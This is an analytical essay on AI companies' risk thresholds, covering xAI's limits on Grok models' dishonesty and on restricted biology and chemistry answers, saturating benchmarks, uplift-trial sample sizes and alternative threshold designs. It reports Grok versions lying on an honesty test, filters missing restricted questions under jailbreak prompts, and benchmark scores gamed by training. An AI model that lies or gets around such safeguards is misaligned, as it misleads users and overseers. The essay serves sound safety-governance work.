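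The numerical limit made xAI's promise easier to check. If xAI had promised only to avoid "significant" dishonesty, it could have argued that 71.9% was not significant in a programming tool, and nobody could have shown otherwise. However, the limit did not stop the release. Microsoft's product page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives the two scores for Grok 4 Fast and suggests keeping reasoning on to reduce dishonesty.

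A model can score within a test's limit even if its true rate is above it. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the version with reasoning lied 49% of the time. If the test's 1,000 questions are a random sample of the situations that might tempt a model to lie, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 46% to 52%.

The later scores are hard to compare with the earlier ones. For Grok 4.5, xAI stopped counting answers as lies when the model was obviously playing a role, which seems sensible for questions like the one about mammoths. But xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gives no score under the old grading, so readers cannot tell how much of the fall from 27% to 0.67% came from a more honest model.

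### The limit on restricted questions

The 1-in-20 limit looks more relevant to harm, but xAI did not specify whether it applied only to plain questions or also to jailbreaks. With Grok 4.1, the filter that screens users' questions missed 3% of restricted biology questions when testers asked them directly and 20% when they used adversarial prompts. For chemistry, the figures were 0% and 12%. The direct results suggest that Grok 4.1 met the limit comfortably, while the adversarial results suggest that it might not have. Neither set is conclusive, because the model may refuse some questions that get past the filter, and xAI did not report how often restricted questions were answered with both safeguards in place.

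A low average rate is also a poor measure of how likely a determined user is to succeed. If each rewording of a question had an independent 1-in-20 chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 14 rewordings would have about a 51% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95¹⁴). AI Lab Watch also points out that a user who finds one jailbreak that always works can keep using it.

A clearer limit would specify the attack and the number of attempts. The security company Gray Swan does this in its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often a model's safeguards fail within one jailbreak attempt in the company's own tests. For biology, the safeguards on Google's Gemini 4 Neon failed 6.2% of the time, which would be just over a 1-in-20 limit if that limit covered these attacks.

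### Why fixed tests go out of date

Both of xAI's limits concerned behaviour, but the company had also considered limits on capability. Its February 2025 draft *Risk Management Framework* listed example cut-offs for six public tests but left the real figures as "X%". The August version dropped the examples. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a model's results on several of the same tests 14 months after the draft.

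| Test | Example cut-off | Comparison score in the draft | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical virology | 15% | 22.1% for expert virologists; 35.4% for the best models | 54% |
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 65% | 82.2% for GPT-4 | 91% |
| Errors in laboratory protocols | 50% | 79% for human experts | 79% |
| Hacking challenges | 30% | 35% for a leading model | 53% |

Existing models had already passed three of these four cut-offs when xAI published them. If xAI had adopted them, nearly every new model would have been over the limit, and the results would not have helped anyone decide which models needed more protection.

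Raising the cut-offs would work only for a while, because tests saturate, meaning that most models score near the top. On the test of hazardous biology knowledge, Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 both scored 87%, and Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 both scored about 91%. The Frontier Model Forum advises choosing tests that still distinguish between models and replacing them with harder ones when they no longer do. A framework that names a test therefore needs a way to replace it.

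Scores also depend on how a test is run. xAI reported 60% for Grok 4 on the virology test in November 2025 and 55% for the same model in April 2026, possibly because the November figure covered only questions without images. With a cut-off of 58%, the model would have been above the threshold in November and below it in April. xAI also discovered in November that it had used only the English prompts in its earlier refusal tests, although the prompt set covered six languages.

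A bigger problem is that these tests mostly measure knowledge. The best models had outscored expert virologists by January 2025, but in Hong and colleagues' trial later that year, novices with AI were no more likely than those without it to complete the core laboratory tasks.

Fixed tests also give a company something to train for. AI Lab Watch warns that a low MASK score would mean less the harder a company worked to achieve it. Even without cheating, a company that trains a model on similar questions may improve its score far more than the model's honesty elsewhere. Gray Swan keeps its questions private to keep them out of training data. But outsiders then cannot inspect the questions, and if the private test is the company's own, like xAI's set of restricted questions, they must also trust the company.

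Some secrecy is justified, because an attacker could learn from a detailed biology threshold which obstacles a model removes. xAI reserves the right to redact its publications to protect public safety. But the danger usually comes from the questions or the attack scenario, not the cut-off. A company could publish "40% on our troubleshooting test", with a general description of the test and the scores of human experts, without revealing the questions.

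### How many people a twofold rule would need

An uplift trial avoids some of these problems because it measures what people can do with a model. A company could then write a threshold such as "twofold uplift". But trials need many participants to measure uplift that precisely.

Suppose 5% of novices can complete a laboratory project without the model. A trial with 75 people in each group can reliably detect an increase only if the model raises that share to about 20% or more, a fourfold uplift. Detecting a doubling to 10% takes about 435 people in each group.

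"Reliably" here refers to two conventions. At the usual 5% significance level, a trial of a model that makes no difference has about a 1-in-20 chance of producing a "significant" result by luck. With 80% power, a trial has a four-in-five chance of finding an effect that really is as large as the one it was designed to detect. If p₀ is the success rate without the model and p₁ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

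n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The 7.85 comes from the two conventions and would be larger if researchers wanted more certainty. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 432. The table uses a slightly more exact version of the formula.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | Uplift | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | Twofold | About 2,300 |
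| 5% | 10% | Twofold | About 435 |
| 25% | 50% | Twofold | About 58 |
| 5% | 15% | Threefold | About 140 |
| 5% | 20% | Fourfold | About 75 |

Testing whether a model doubles novices' success rate takes about 40 times as many people on a project that 1% of novices can complete unaided as on one that 25% can. This is a problem for weapons thresholds, which concern projects that almost no novice could complete alone. Researchers could test an easier step instead, but doubling success at one step may do little to raise the chance of completing the whole project.

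A trial with 75 people per group, about the size of Hong and colleagues' trial, would fail to detect a real doubling from 5% to 10% nearly four times out of five. 870 people attending that trial's 39 four-hour sessions would spend about 136,000 hours in the laboratory.

Even a trial with 435 people per group would usually show only that the model helps, not that it at least doubles success. To show a doubling, the whole range of plausible values for the increase has to lie above twofold. If a model really tripled success from 5% to 15%, a trial would need about 1,200 people per group for a four-in-five chance of showing that it more than doubled success. If the model had no effect, ruling out a doubling would take about 620 people per group.

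Most trials of a twofold rule that a company could afford would therefore be inconclusive, so the rule has to specify what happens after an inconclusive result. If a company needs safeguards only after a trial has shown a twofold uplift, it can avoid them by running a small trial. If it needs safeguards until a trial has ruled out a twofold uplift, it has a reason to run a large one. Two companies could adopt the same number and treat the same model in opposite ways, depending on which version of the rule they use.

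### Designs between words and numbers

A company can make a threshold more precise without relying on one permanent number. The table compares three ways to do this, using invented wording for a threshold about known biological weapons.

| Design | Invented example | Main judgement left |
|---|---|---|
| Words with a current indicator | The model "significantly helps" novices; during 2026, a score above 40% on a named test is a warning | Whether the test still tracks the danger |
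| Reference date, population and examples | The model helps biology graduates with a year and $50,000 far more than the tools of 2021 would, as in the examples listed | Which example a new case resembles |
| Probability of harm | The model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by more than 1 in 200 | The estimates behind the probability |

A company could keep qualitative thresholds in its framework and publish a separate, dated list of tests and cut-offs before it tests each model. This would solve one of the problems that led Anthropic to stop naming tests in advance, which is that good tests change too often. OpenAI's indicative thresholds are close to this, but outsiders see the cut-offs only alongside the results. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses a similar structure across seven areas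 of risk, with "red lines" for intolerable danger and "yellow lines" as early warnings.

An indicator needs a published cut-off. xAI called Grok 4.5's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry "sub-threshold" and its MASK score a "release indicator", but gave no cut-off for either. An assessor would also have to decide what to do when indicators give conflicting results, as they did for Astra in biology.

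*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) supports thresholds that specify both a baseline without AI and the attacker's skill, since a model that can automate an attack for an expert may not be able to do so for a novice.

Examples could replace a number for the amount of help if they cover both sides of the threshold. A company might write that saving a graduate a week of reading does not count, but rescuing a failed experiment that would have ended the project does. An assessor would still have to judge the cases in between.

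*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats the British government's advice that different evaluators should be able to agree on whether a model has met a threshold. Before adopting a threshold's wording, a company could test this by asking two teams to classify the same 20 invented cases separately. Any cases they classified differently would show where the wording needed another example.

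A threshold set as a probability of harm comes closest to what people care about, and it would let a company compare biological and cyber risks on one scale. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* advises starting with a few defined scenarios, because nobody can model every route to harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes Bayesian networks, which break a scenario into linked events and give each a probability that depends on the events before it.

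Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting the materials, then a 1% chance of completing the laboratory work, then a 10% chance of releasing the agent effectively. The chance of success is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. If a model triples the chance of completing the laboratory work, the chance of success rises to 3 in 10,000. With five attackers a year, the model raises the yearly chance of at least one success by about 1 in 1,000, which is below the table's limit of 1 in 200. With 50 attackers, the increase is about 1 in 100, which is above the limit.

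A company that wanted to stay below the limit could assume only five attackers as easily as it could read "significant" narrowly. But if it published its estimates, a critic could point to the figure they disputed and show how much the result depended on it.

Companies have made little use of this design. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), SaferAI's reviewers scored OpenAI 10% on combining scenarios with probabilities, because OpenAI quantifies severe harm but not its likelihood. xAI now promises to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but does not publish the level of risk it would accept. The Frontier Model Forum expects choosing such a level to require difficult discussions about values, and wants people from outside the companies to take part.
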